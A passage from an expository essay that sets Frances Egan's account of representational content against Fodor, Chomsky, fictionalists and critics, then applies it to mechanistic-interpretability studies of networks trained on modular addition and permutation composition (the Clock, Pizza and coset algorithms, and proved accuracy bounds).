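The reviewers also argue that Egan must sort vehicles either entirely by what is inside the subject or partly by the environment. For computational theories, she has already chosen the first option. Her choice is less clear for perceptual experiences, which she sorts in her book by the external things that typically produce them.

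### Which premise matters most

The third premise does not establish the conclusion by itself. Visua's states would be of the same type on a planet where they did not correlate with edges, so the correlation is no more essential to them than the content is. Yet Egan includes the correlation in the theory proper, as part of the ecological component, so something can belong to the theory without being essential to a vehicle.

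Egan keeps content out of the theory because the correlations don't fix a definite content, and only the theorist's choices do. Her argument depends most on the first premise. If a natural relation did fix what the frog's state represents, that would be one more fact about the frog and its surroundings, and the theory could include it. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan likewise writes that the pragmatic elements in content attribution are what motivate treating it as a gloss.

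The argument still depends on its other premises. If states had their cognitive contents essentially, those contents would belong to the theory no matter what determined them. Egan also assumes that the correlations can explain an organism's success without appeal to content, which some philosophers deny.

Egan thinks theorists would probably need a gloss even if someone discovered the right natural relation. A full statement of that relation might be too complicated to help anyone understand what meaning is. The relation might also hold for mindless things such as plants, whose internal clocks some people describe as representing time. These reasons support keeping the gloss, but they would not exclude content from the theory.

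### What the gloss is for

The gloss mainly links the theory to the capacity that researchers set out to explain, which they usually describe in everyday terms. They ask how people see what is where, but Marr's theory is about filters and zero-crossings. Saying that some of the resulting structures represent edges shows how the mathematics bears on that question. In a reply to the philosopher Mohan Matthen, Egan writes that a theory that abandons commonsense concepts must at some point "double back" and show that it has answered the questions common sense raised. She thinks explanatory glosses are a general feature of science. One reason to keep them separate from theories is that theorists want a theory to hold even where a particular gloss would not apply.

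A gloss also draws attention to one item in a long causal chain. Light from a fly reaches the frog's retina, cells fire, the tongue shoots out and the fly ends up in the frog's stomach. A biologist who says that the cells represent a fly is emphasizing what normally makes them fire, while one who says that they represent food is emphasizing what happens afterwards. Such labels help researchers and students keep track of a process with many stages.

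Labels can also stand in for unfinished theory, as Egan already held in 1999. Researchers may describe a capacity as getting "shape from shading" before they know how the visual system does it, or say that something in the brain represents edges before they know which structures are involved. Such a label has no theory to gloss yet, but it helps researchers form hypotheses. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that labels are too important in finding vehicles to count as a mere gloss. Egan replies that a label's role in a discovery doesn't make it part of the finished theory.

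Finally, a gloss lets theorists sort a mechanism's runs into accurate and mistaken ones. Egan counts a run as accurate when the normal conditions for a structure cause it, and as mistaken when something else does.

### Misrepresentation

A shadow across a bare wall can produce the same row of light intensities as the edge of a table. Marr's filter then gives the same output for both, and the calculation is correct each time. But if the theorist has said that the resulting structure represents the edge of an object, the structure misrepresents the shadow. On Egan's account, this kind of misrepresentation occurs when a device computes its usual function but fails at the cognitive task.

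Her other example is an Ames room, which has slanting walls but looks rectangular from one spot. Visitors misjudge the room's shape even though nothing has gone wrong with their visual systems. By contrast, the calculator that someone dropped in water fails to compute its usual function and misrepresents a sum.

Because errors of the first kind depend on a gloss, they depend partly on what a theorist wants to explain. The frog that swallows a pellet has misrepresented it if the theorist chose *fly* as the content, but not if the theorist chose *small dark moving thing*. This choice doesn't change what happens to the frog, which has swallowed a piece of metal and is still hungry. The theory proper can describe and explain these facts, and the gloss is needed only to call the episode a misrepresentation.

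### Fodor, Chomsky and fictionalism

Egan's view lies between two others. She calls one of them, which she finds in Fodor, Hyper Representationalism. It requires that mental representations have their contents essentially, that they can misrepresent, and that a natural relation determines what they represent. Egan keeps only the requirement that they can misrepresent. Fodor wanted a natural relation because he thought meaning could not be a basic feature of the world and, if real, "must be something else".

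Egan agrees that meaning is not basic, but she thinks a theory meant to explain how minds represent things should not begin with states that already have all the marks of meaning. The theory proper can be fully naturalistic without a relation of Fodor's kind, because the choices that depend on human interests stay in the gloss.

Chomsky goes to the other extreme, which Egan calls Ersatz Representationalism. He writes that there is "no meaningful question" about the content of a frog's "representation of" a fly. The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that a unicorn-picture is a kind of picture, not a picture of an actual unicorn. Similarly, an "edge representation" would be a kind of internal structure, which theorists identify by its role in processing.

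Egan agrees that theorists sort structures by their roles and that talk of edges belongs to the informal presentation. But she objects that if representations need not represent anything, any state between a stimulus and a response could count as one. She also thinks Chomsky underrates the informal presentation. He wants to remove expressions such as "solving a problem" and "making a mistake" from science because they reflect parochial human interests. Egan accepts that they do, but replies that theories of vision and language are meant to explain capacities people already describe in these terms. Biology has a parochial subject too, since the difference between living and non-living matter is just as arbitrary from the point of view of fundamental physics.

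Fictionalists treat talk of mental representations as a useful fiction, much as a teacher might describe electrons as tiny planets. Egan rejects this because fictional objects can't cause anything, whereas the vehicles in a well-confirmed theory are real and have effects. This answers fictionalists who think the vehicles are fictions, but it is less effective against those who accept the vehicles and treat only their contents as fictions. Egan can reply that the facts limit which contents a theorist may assign. For example, they rule out saying that the frog's internal state represents the Dow Jones index. But the facts can also limit a useful fiction, so the difference between her view and this kind of fictionalism is small.

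### Beliefs and the theorist's own aims

Neander doubts that Egan has a stable position of her own. If content depends on what theorists aim to explain, it depends on mental states that themselves have content. An aim to explain vision, for example, is about vision. Neander asks what gives these aims their content. If nothing does, Egan has treated content as a basic feature of the world after all. Egan replied in the discussion of Neander's paper that her account describes how cognitive scientists assign content and is not a theory of the real nature of content.

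That reply is harder to use because the 2025 book extends the account to beliefs. In her summary of the book, Egan says that attributing content to mental states is "always pragmatically motivated". A biologist's aims are mental states too, so their content would depend on the purposes of whoever describes them, and those purposes would raise the same question. Egan could say that the aims have real causes and effects however anyone describes them. This would explain how they influence the biologist's choice of label, but not what makes them aims to explain vision.

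Orlandi raises another difficulty about beliefs. Saying that someone believes it is raining picks out the inner state that makes her take an umbrella, not one that makes her laugh uncontrollably. A realist can say that this description works because she stands in a real relation to a representation of the rain. For a structure such as EDGE, Egan can instead say that theorists chose the label because the structure normally occurs where there are edges. Her explanation for a belief about Napoleon, whom nobody alive has met, is less obvious.

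Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, accepts Egan's account of how scientists use representational talk and shares her doubts about finding a natural relation, but objects to the consequences for ordinary thought. She draws on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who contrasted the manifest image, in which people have thoughts and act for reasons, with the scientific image of the world. Chirimuuta quotes Egan as saying that in a naturalistic explanation "such notions as representation and content will eventually drop out", and takes this to mean that Egan would give up the manifest image if she had to choose between the two.

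Chirimuuta argues that science gives no reason for such a choice. In her view, scientific explanation deals only in causes from the start, so the absence of meaning from a finished theory is not a discovery. Similarly, when a metal detector finds nothing in a field, that is no evidence that the ground contains no wood.

In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan denies that anyone has to choose between the images. She says she is criticizing philosophers who mix them, for example by treating everyday talk of beliefs as an early form of cognitive science. She also doubts that reasons and causes can be cleanly separated in practice. When people explain an action by a belief, they are looking for the action's cause but also judging whether the action was reasonable, and these judgements help make behaviour more predictable. Egan doesn't answer Chirimuuta's argument about evidence, but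 she doesn't need to in order to keep cognitive content in the gloss, because a content can be real in everyday life without being part of a computational theory.

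## How a trained network performs modular addition

Egan's examples come mostly from theories of the brain, where nobody can check every step of a proposed computation against the neurons. Researchers can do this for a network trained to add modulo 113, because they can read and change every number inside it. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues published the founding account of how trained transformers perform modular addition.

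The adder takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs a + b modulo 113. It has a single layer, with one round of attention followed by one MLP. In each of 40,000 training passes, a program ran the network on all its training pairs and computed the loss, a penalty that is small when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1. The program then adjusted the weights to reduce the loss. It also shrank every weight a little, a procedure called weight decay, so that weights stayed large only if they helped reduce the loss.

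In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "grokking" to a network's sudden success on new examples long after it has learned its training examples. One of their networks, trained on division modulo 97, got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on new ones. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the adder, which showed the same delay, to find out what had changed inside it.

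### The algorithm

Some researchers call the network's method Fourier multiplication, because it describes numbers using waves, as Fourier analysis does. Others call it the clock algorithm. It is easiest to picture as a set of dials, each with one hand.

Each dial has a frequency, a whole number k. When the input number goes up by 1, the hand turns by k/113 of a circle. In radians, the number a puts the hand at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call its key frequencies. At frequency 14, the number 100 turns the hand through 1,400/113 of a circle, or 12 full turns and 44/113 of another.

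The embedding gives the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the tip of the hand. The network doesn't need to calculate them, because training can put any values in the embedding table (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*).

The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two angles on each dial. They do this with the standard identities for adding angles. If x stands for the angle w_k·a and y for the angle w_k·b, then x + y is the combined angle w_k(a + b), and its cosine is

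cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The matching identity for the sine is

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

At frequency 14, the hand for 50 is at 22/113 of a circle. Adding the 44/113 for 100 gives 66/113, which is also the hand's position for 37. Full turns don't change the hand's position, so the network needs no separate step to reduce the sum modulo 113.

The identities require multiplication, which is hard for a network that mostly adds numbers and scales them by fixed weights. Attention is one way to multiply, because a head multiplies the information at each position by a weight that depends on the inputs. In two of the adder's four heads, both the weight and the information are waves of the same frequency, so the result contains products such as cos(w_k·a) cos(w_k·b). The other two heads mainly amplify the embedding's waves.

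The MLP offers another way, which Nanda and Lieberum found very surprising. It only sets negative values to zero, but doing this to a sum of two waves produces something close to their product. With x and y as before, their approximation is

max(0, 0.5 + cos x + cos y) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos x + 0.695 cos y + 0.43 cos x cos y.

The last term is the product that the identities call for. Later weights can cancel the other terms by combining many neurons.

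Finally, the output layer gives a score to each candidate answer c. On each dial, it turns the hand back by the angle for c and checks how close the hand comes to its starting point:

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k·c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k·c)

The cosine and sine of w_k·c are fixed for each candidate, so the network can store them as weights and needs only to scale and add. The score for c is a weighted sum over the key frequencies,

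score(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where α_k is the weight for frequency k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single dial would rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin. For 100 plus 50, the dial at frequency 14 gives the correct answer, 37, a cosine of 1 and 45 a cosine of 0.998, because eight steps at that frequency bring the hand almost back to where it started. At frequency 35, the cosine for 45 is −0.990. Adding the two cosines therefore leaves 45 with a much lower score than 37, and the other frequencies lower the scores of other near misses.

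### A worked example with seven numbers

We can work through the same method by hand with 7 in place of 113. Suppose the network uses frequencies 1 and 2 with equal weights, and a = 3 and b = 5. The right answer is 1, since 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

At frequency 1, each step turns the hand by a seventh of a circle, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 puts it at 154.3 degrees, where the cosine is −0.90 and the sine is 0.43. The number 5 puts it at 257.1 degrees, where the cosine is −0.22 and the sine is −0.97. The identities then give

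cos(w_1(3 + 5)) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(w_1(3 + 5)) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78.

These are the coordinates of a hand at 51.4 degrees, the position for the number 1. The same calculation at frequency 2 gives a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the position for 1 on the faster dial. Turning each hand back by the angle for each candidate gives these scores:

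| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The next-highest scores are about 0.40, for 0 and 2. The right answer scores 1.60 higher than these with both frequencies, but would score only 0.38 higher with frequency 1 alone. At frequency 2, the next-highest scores are for 4 and 5, which score low at frequency 1.

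### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence that the network works this way. They first used the Fourier transform to look for waves in its weights and activations. The transform rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus cosine and sine waves at 56 frequencies. Any list of 113 numbers can be rewritten this way, but the network's weights need surprisingly few of the waves. Only six frequencies are noticeably present in the embedding, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five. The same waves turn up throughout the network. For example, one attention head's weights rise and fall at frequency 35, and one MLP neuron's activation at frequency 42.

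This regularity would be an odd coincidence if the network worked in some unrelated way, but it doesn't show what the network does with the waves. To find out, the researchers looked at the weights that turn the 512 MLP values into 113 scores. These weights form a matrix whose rank is the number of independent directions in activation space that affect the scores. The rank could be as high as 113, but it is approximately 10, with one cosine direction and one sine direction for each of the five key frequencies. When the researchers rebuilt the matrix from these ten directions, the error was less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's overall size.

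They then measured how far the MLP activations lie along each direction for every pair of inputs. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, these measurements should follow cos(w_k(a + b)) or sin(w_k(a + b)). These functions account for between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variation, depending on the direction. The full formula for the scores, a sum of five cosines with only five adjustable weights, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the more than 1.4 million scores the network produces across all pairs and candidates.

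The third line of evidence concerns individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a formula built from waves of a single frequency and their products accounts for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activation. These neurons also affect the output scores mainly at the frequency they respond to. For example, the 44 neurons that respond at frequency 14 affect the scores almost entirely through waves of frequency 14.

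Good fits can still mislead, since a formula may match a neuron's activation without capturing the part that matters for the answer. The researchers therefore replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss again:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) terms in the MLP activations | 0.00000006 |
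| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the adder does worse than a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability, which would have a loss of about 4.73. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

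These interventions are the strongest evidence for the algorithm, because they show that the network depends on the waves and on little else. Several of them also improved the network's performance. The formulas therefore describe a slightly idealized version of the trained network, much as calling a calculator an adder ignores the limits of its display.

Nanda and Lieberum didn't know why the embedding contains a sixth frequency that the neurons don't use. They also found a group of neurons that are always active and belong to no particular frequency, and they weren't sure how the network uses them. Later researchers have questioned how widely the algorithm applies, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

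### How training produces the algorithm

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the same network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its training pairs without using these frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them from the scores increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs, so the network was coming to rely on them, but it still did badly on new pairs. Its performance on new pairs suddenly improved between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized answers.

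So the network had formed its general method before grokking made the method visible in its outputs. The delay depends on the training conditions. Networks trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs generalized straight away, while a typical network trained without weight decay never generalized.

Which frequencies a network uses seems to be an accident of its random starting weights. Four other networks with the same design ended up with three or four key frequencies each. One of them used 2, 9, 19 and 31. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in simpler networks without attention. It shows mathematically that each neuron starts with a mix of different frequencies, and that the one that comes to dominate during training is the one that happens to start out strongest and with its input and output waves best aligned.

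He and colleagues also explain how noisy neurons can together produce a reliable answer. In their main example, 512 neurons add numbers modulo 23. Each neuron responds to a single frequency and makes a noisy contribution to the scores. But the waves of neurons that share a frequency are shifted by different amounts, spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their contributions. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

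Together, those 512 neurons use all 11 available frequencies, whereas the 113-hour adder uses 5 out of 56. How much a network relies on a few frequencies seems to depend on its type. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared networks that add modulo 97 and found that the five strongest frequencies made up 98.5 per cent of the embedding in a transformer and about 75 per cent in networks without attention.

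Nanda and colleagues report that all of their networks that learned to generalize with weight decay used some version of the algorithm. The formula did not always fit as well as in their main example. One network, trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, had only two key frequencies, and the formula accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in its scores.

### The adder in Egan's terms

Neither Egan nor Nanda and colleagues describe the adder in her terms, but her account of the calculator extends to it easily. The function is addition modulo 113, and the algorithm is the series of steps from angles to scores. The vehicles are states of the network, and the interpretation function maps them to numbers. For 100 plus 50, the main vehicles and their mathematical contents are:

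| Stage | Vehicle | Mathematical content |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Two lists, each with a single 1, at positions 100 and 50 | The numbers 100 and 50 |
| Embedding | Measurements along cosine and sine directions for each input | The cosines and sines of the angles for 100 and 50 |
| MLP | Measurements along ten directions | The cosines and sines of the angles for 100 + 50 |
| Output | The highest score, at position 37 | The number 37 |

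Vehicle and content are easy to confuse here because researchers describe both with numbers. At frequency 14, the measurement along the cosine direction is roughly 44.1 times the cosine of the combined angle. For 100 plus 50, the cosine is about −0.86, so the measurement should be about −38. The −38 describes the vehicle, which is a state of the network, just as "2 volts" describes the state of a calculator's chip. The interpretation function maps that state to its content, −0.86.

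The realization function groups physical states into these vehicles in several stages. A computer chip holds patterns of high and low voltages, which programmers group into binary digits and then into the 512 activation values. Nanda and colleagues in effect add another stage when they combine the 512 values into ten measurements. Two patterns of activation then count as the same vehicle if they agree on all ten measurements, whatever their other differences. For example, 113 pairs of inputs add up to 37 on this clock, and all should give approximately the same ten measurements.

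The researchers tested this grouping by keeping only the ten measurements and discarding everything else in the MLP layer, and the network performed better. This is good evidence that the network doesn't need the differences the grouping ignores, even if the researchers chose the grouping to suit the algorithm.

Egan requires the mapping from states to numbers to be fairly direct, so that a wall doesn't count as an adding machine. The network meets this requirement at its inputs and outputs. Nanda and colleagues fixed which position stood for which number before training, and under that assignment the trained network gave the right sums for nearly 9,000 pairs that weren't in its training data.

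Nobody fixed the mapping for the intermediate states in advance. The researchers worked it out from the trained weights, and a network with different key frequencies needs a different mapping. Their choice was still constrained, because the mapping for a given network has to work for all 12,769 pairs at once and predict what happens when someone removes a direction, whereas the wall's mapping predicts nothing.

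Other networks show that the same function, and at least a similar algorithm, can have quite different realizations. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network to add modulo 113. A recurrent network has no attention. It reads the inputs one at a time and updates a single internal state, which in this case was a list of 256 values. The trained network used six frequencies, and the matrix that produced its scores had 12 significant directions, again two for each frequency.

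Rangamani also removed the frequencies from that matrix. Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher. When Rangamani removed them one after another, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent for the first two, then fell to 87.3, 28.3, 6.2 and finally 0.885 per cent, which is what guessing would achieve. So the recurrent network's vehicles for different frequencies are partly redundant.

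Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, kept the dimensions of the original transformer but restricted most of its weights to −1 and +1. The network again relied on a few key frequencies, with more noise than the original, although Li had expected that such coarse weights might lead to a simpler, more readable method. Li notes that the experiments don't establish exactly which algorithm the network learned, so they are better evidence that the two networks compute the same function than that they use the same algorithm.

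### Where the account uses number words

Nanda and colleagues explain the algorithm in terms of numbers, as in "Given two numbers a and b", but they often present their evidence in terms of the network alone. They report the rank of the output matrix, the fraction of its size that a reconstruction misses, and the loss after removing a direction, which are all facts about weights, activations and scores.

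Some descriptions combine terms for the network with terms for the mathematics. In the claim that certain directions "represent" cos(w_k(a + b)), the directions belong to the network and the cosine belongs to the mathematics. Philosophers also describe these networks in terms of numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), for example, describes the method as a trick of "representing numbers on several circles at once". None of these descriptions mentions hours or employees, so the contents they assign are mathematical, not cognitive.

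The researchers label one of the network's inputs 36 and list it next to 37, but the network never receives a numeral. Power and colleagues describe the inputs in such experiments as "discrete symbols with no internal structure", whose properties a network can learn only from how they combine.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on these names. If the names of the 113 tokens were shuffled, the output matrix would still have a rank of about 10, and removing the same ten directions would still ruin the network's performance. But the waves would no longer be visible. In the example with seven numbers, the cosines at frequency 1 for the numbers 0 to 6 are 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62. These values trace a smooth wave in that order but look irregular when shuffled.

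To find the key frequencies with a Fourier transform, the researchers had to list the tokens in numerical order, which meant already using the interpretation function. The order that reveals the waves also depends on the task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that revealing them in networks trained on modular multiplication requires a different order.

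## Does the mathematical description explain everything the network does?

The Fourier description of the 113-hour adder predicts its answers and much of what happens inside it. Whether it leaves anything out depends on what it is supposed to explain. Someone might want a description of a network to account for any of five things:

1. the output on every input;
2. the internal activations that lead to the output;
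3. what happens when someone intervenes on those activations;
4. the errors and noise that remain;
5. why training produced this solution and not another.

The mathematical function specifies only the network's outputs. Addition modulo 113 gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs of inputs, but a lookup table with that many entries would compute the same function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a match in outputs "behavioural faithfulness". They contrast it with "explanatory faithfulness", which also requires the steps of the explanation to match the network's activations, layer by layer.

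Egan's theory proper is meant to cover the activations, since it includes the algorithm and the structures the algorithm works on. It should also cover interventions, because Egan holds that the mapping from physical states to numbers specifies the causal organization behind a capacity, and a claim about causes implies something about what would happen if someone changed them. She doesn't claim to cover noise, and she grants that any physical system has much more causal organization than the capacity requires. The theory proper doesn't cover training either, since its ecological component explains why computing a function is useful, not how the system came to compute it.

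### The Clock and the Pizza

Marr pointed out that many algorithms can compute the same function, and modular addition is an example. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention learned the 113-hour adder's method, which they named the Clock. They fixed another network's attention to always weight both numbers equally. That network couldn't use attention to multiply, and it learned a different method, which they named the Pizza.

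The Pizza also starts with hands on dials, but it averages the positions of the two tips. For 3 + 5, which equals 1 on the seven-number clock, the tips at frequency 1 are at (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97), so their midpoint is at about (−0.56, −0.27). Other pairs that add up to 1 have different midpoints, but all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the dial. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas around the lines look like slices of pizza. The network has to determine which slice contains the midpoint.

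It does this by doubling an angle. The midpoint for 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 205.7 degrees, and the midpoint for 0 and 1 lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 25.7 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 51.4 degrees once we ignore full turns, and that is the hand's position for 1. At each frequency, the score for a candidate c is then

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The first factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal and close to 0 when their hands point in nearly opposite directions. It is 0.62 for 3 and 5. The numbers 2 and 6 also add up to 1 on this clock, but the factor is only 0.22 because their hands are almost opposite. For 2 and 6, the right answer therefore scores 0.08 higher than the next-best answers, compared with 0.38 higher for the Clock.

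Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. When they restricted the Pizza network to a single dial, it got only 32.8 per cent of all sums right, and at certain differences between a and b it got every sum wrong. The Clock network's accuracy on a single dial did not depend on the difference. With three dials, the Pizza network got 91.4 per cent right and the Clock network 100 per cent. The researchers also measured how sensitive the scores were to small changes in each input's embedding. Averaging treats the two inputs alike, so in a Pizza network the two sensitivities should match. On a scale where 100 per cent is a perfect match, the result was 99.37 per cent for the Pizza network and 33.36 per cent for the Clock network.

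Both networks compute addition modulo 59, so a theory that gives only the function cannot predict any of these differences. A theory that also gives the algorithm can predict them, and can explain the errors caused by a weakness in that algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues could shift networks from one method to the other by varying how much of the ordinary attention the networks kept. More attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched to the Clock. Some networks used neither method. Both methods need circular embeddings, but only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and fewer than 12 per cent of the deeper ones had them. In other networks the embeddings formed lines or complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms for later work. They knew exactly which function those networks computed but had very little of what Egan calls the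 theory proper.

### When the outputs fit the wrong algorithm

A formula can also fit a network's outputs very well and still misdescribe its method. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network that should have used the Pizza method because its attention was fixed. Yet the Clock formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the Pizza formula for only 86 per cent.

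Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weak extra response in the neurons. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency, but also slightly to twice that frequency. The extra response adds a term to the right answer's score that is largest when the two hands are opposite, where the Pizza is weakest. The total therefore depends much less on the difference between the inputs and looks like the Clock's. When they counted only the part of the neurons' response that doubles the angle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula for 85 per cent.

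They also worked out how the MLP doubles the angle. Earlier researchers had described what goes into this layer and what comes out, but Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling only by running the network on every input. Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron has a characteristic angle φ at its input and almost exactly twice that angle at its output. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. If s stands for w_k(a + b) and t for w_k·c, the neurons' combined output is close to the integral

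∫ max(0, cos(s/2 + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − t),

where φ runs from −π to π. An integral is the area under a curve, and each neuron in effect supplies one thin rectangle of that area. The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the factor that depends on a − b. For the network's four key frequencies, the rectangles miss the true area by 3 to 5 per cent on average.

Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks to see how general this is. Of the 151 networks, counting the original, 100 had matching main input and output frequencies for every neuron. Within those 100, the error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the key frequencies. The integral therefore describes most of these networks well, but not all.

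### Matrices or cosets?

Researchers have also disagreed about the algorithm after studying the same type of network on the same task. The task is to combine two permutations, which are reorderings of a list, such as shuffles of five cards. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same result as one of those 120. The network has to output that one shuffle. Unlike in addition, the order of the two inputs matters.

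In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that networks solve this task with what mathematicians call representations. A representation in this sense assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. It has nothing to do with content. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate c. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

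In their main network, two such representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest did not worsen the network's performance. They also reported recovering the product matrices almost exactly from the network's activations.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on the same task. They found that nearly every neuron sorts the shuffles into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains the 24 shuffles that move the top card to the bottom. The researchers found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is a single number.

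A single neuron can test whether two shuffles together move the top card to the bottom. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it puts the top card. The second contributes one of the same five numbers, depending on the place from which it moves a card to the bottom. The two numbers add up to zero only if the two places are the same, which means that the top card ends up at the bottom. There are 25 combinations of starting and finishing place, and the results for all of them together identify the combined shuffle.

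Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to 0 per cent, while reversing both signs left it at 100 per cent. They also replaced the step that sets negative sums to zero with one that removes the minus sign. On the coset account this should help, because a negative sum is as informative as a positive one. The average loss fell to less than a millionth of its original value. They pointed out that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

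These results are weaker evidence for cosets than they seem. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried the same interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be correct, and the results went in the same direction. A description can therefore correctly predict the results of several interventions and still be wrong about the algorithm.

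Wu and colleagues concluded that both groups had found part of one structure. In the networks they understood, the matrices move a small set of points among themselves. In the most common case, the set has five points, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and each neuron corresponds to one pair of them. The neurons respond to cosets because all the shuffles in a coset move a given point to the same place.

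This structure also helps explain a training result that Chughtai and colleagues could not. Their networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. Wu and colleagues calculated that the common one needs at least 25 neurons, one for each pair of points, while the rarer one needs at least 100.

### What a proved accuracy bound shows

Wu and colleagues also wanted to measure how complete each description was. They used a method that Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced, which turns a description of a network into a proof that the network reaches some minimum accuracy. The proof has four steps:

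1. Build an idealized network that follows the description exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealized network.
3. Find the most that this margin could shrink because the real network's scores differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is too big to disappear.

Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealized network. If the differences can reduce that lead by at most 7, the real network must get this pair right. If they could reduce it by 12, the proof fails for this pair, even though the real network may still be right.

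Anyone could find the exact accuracy by running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, without understanding it at all. A good description should give a similar guarantee with less work. The averages for 100 networks were:

| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' description | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | not reported |

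The 50.4 per cent figure averages two very different groups. For 45 of the networks, the proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy, and for about half it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks did not fit their description. Some, for example, had no neurons for certain pairs of points. The neurons in all 100 networks had shown the patterns that both earlier groups reported, so checking for those patterns had not revealed the problem.

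A high bound shows that whatever the description leaves out can change very few answers. The description may still be incomplete, because the network's scores could differ from the idealized ones without changing which score is highest.

A low bound is harder to interpret, because the proof may be too pessimistic. Yip and colleagues proved that the errors in their rectangles were at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, but the true errors were 3 to 5 per cent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions in their coset proof. The 0 per cent in the table therefore does not refute the coset account, but the account has not yet produced a guarantee.

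### One algorithm behind them all?

Gavin McCracken and colleagues propose a broader unification in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. This works because 91 is 7 times 13. A prime such as 113 can't be factored this way, but they argue that networks do something similar with what they call approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that are neighbours on one of the dials.

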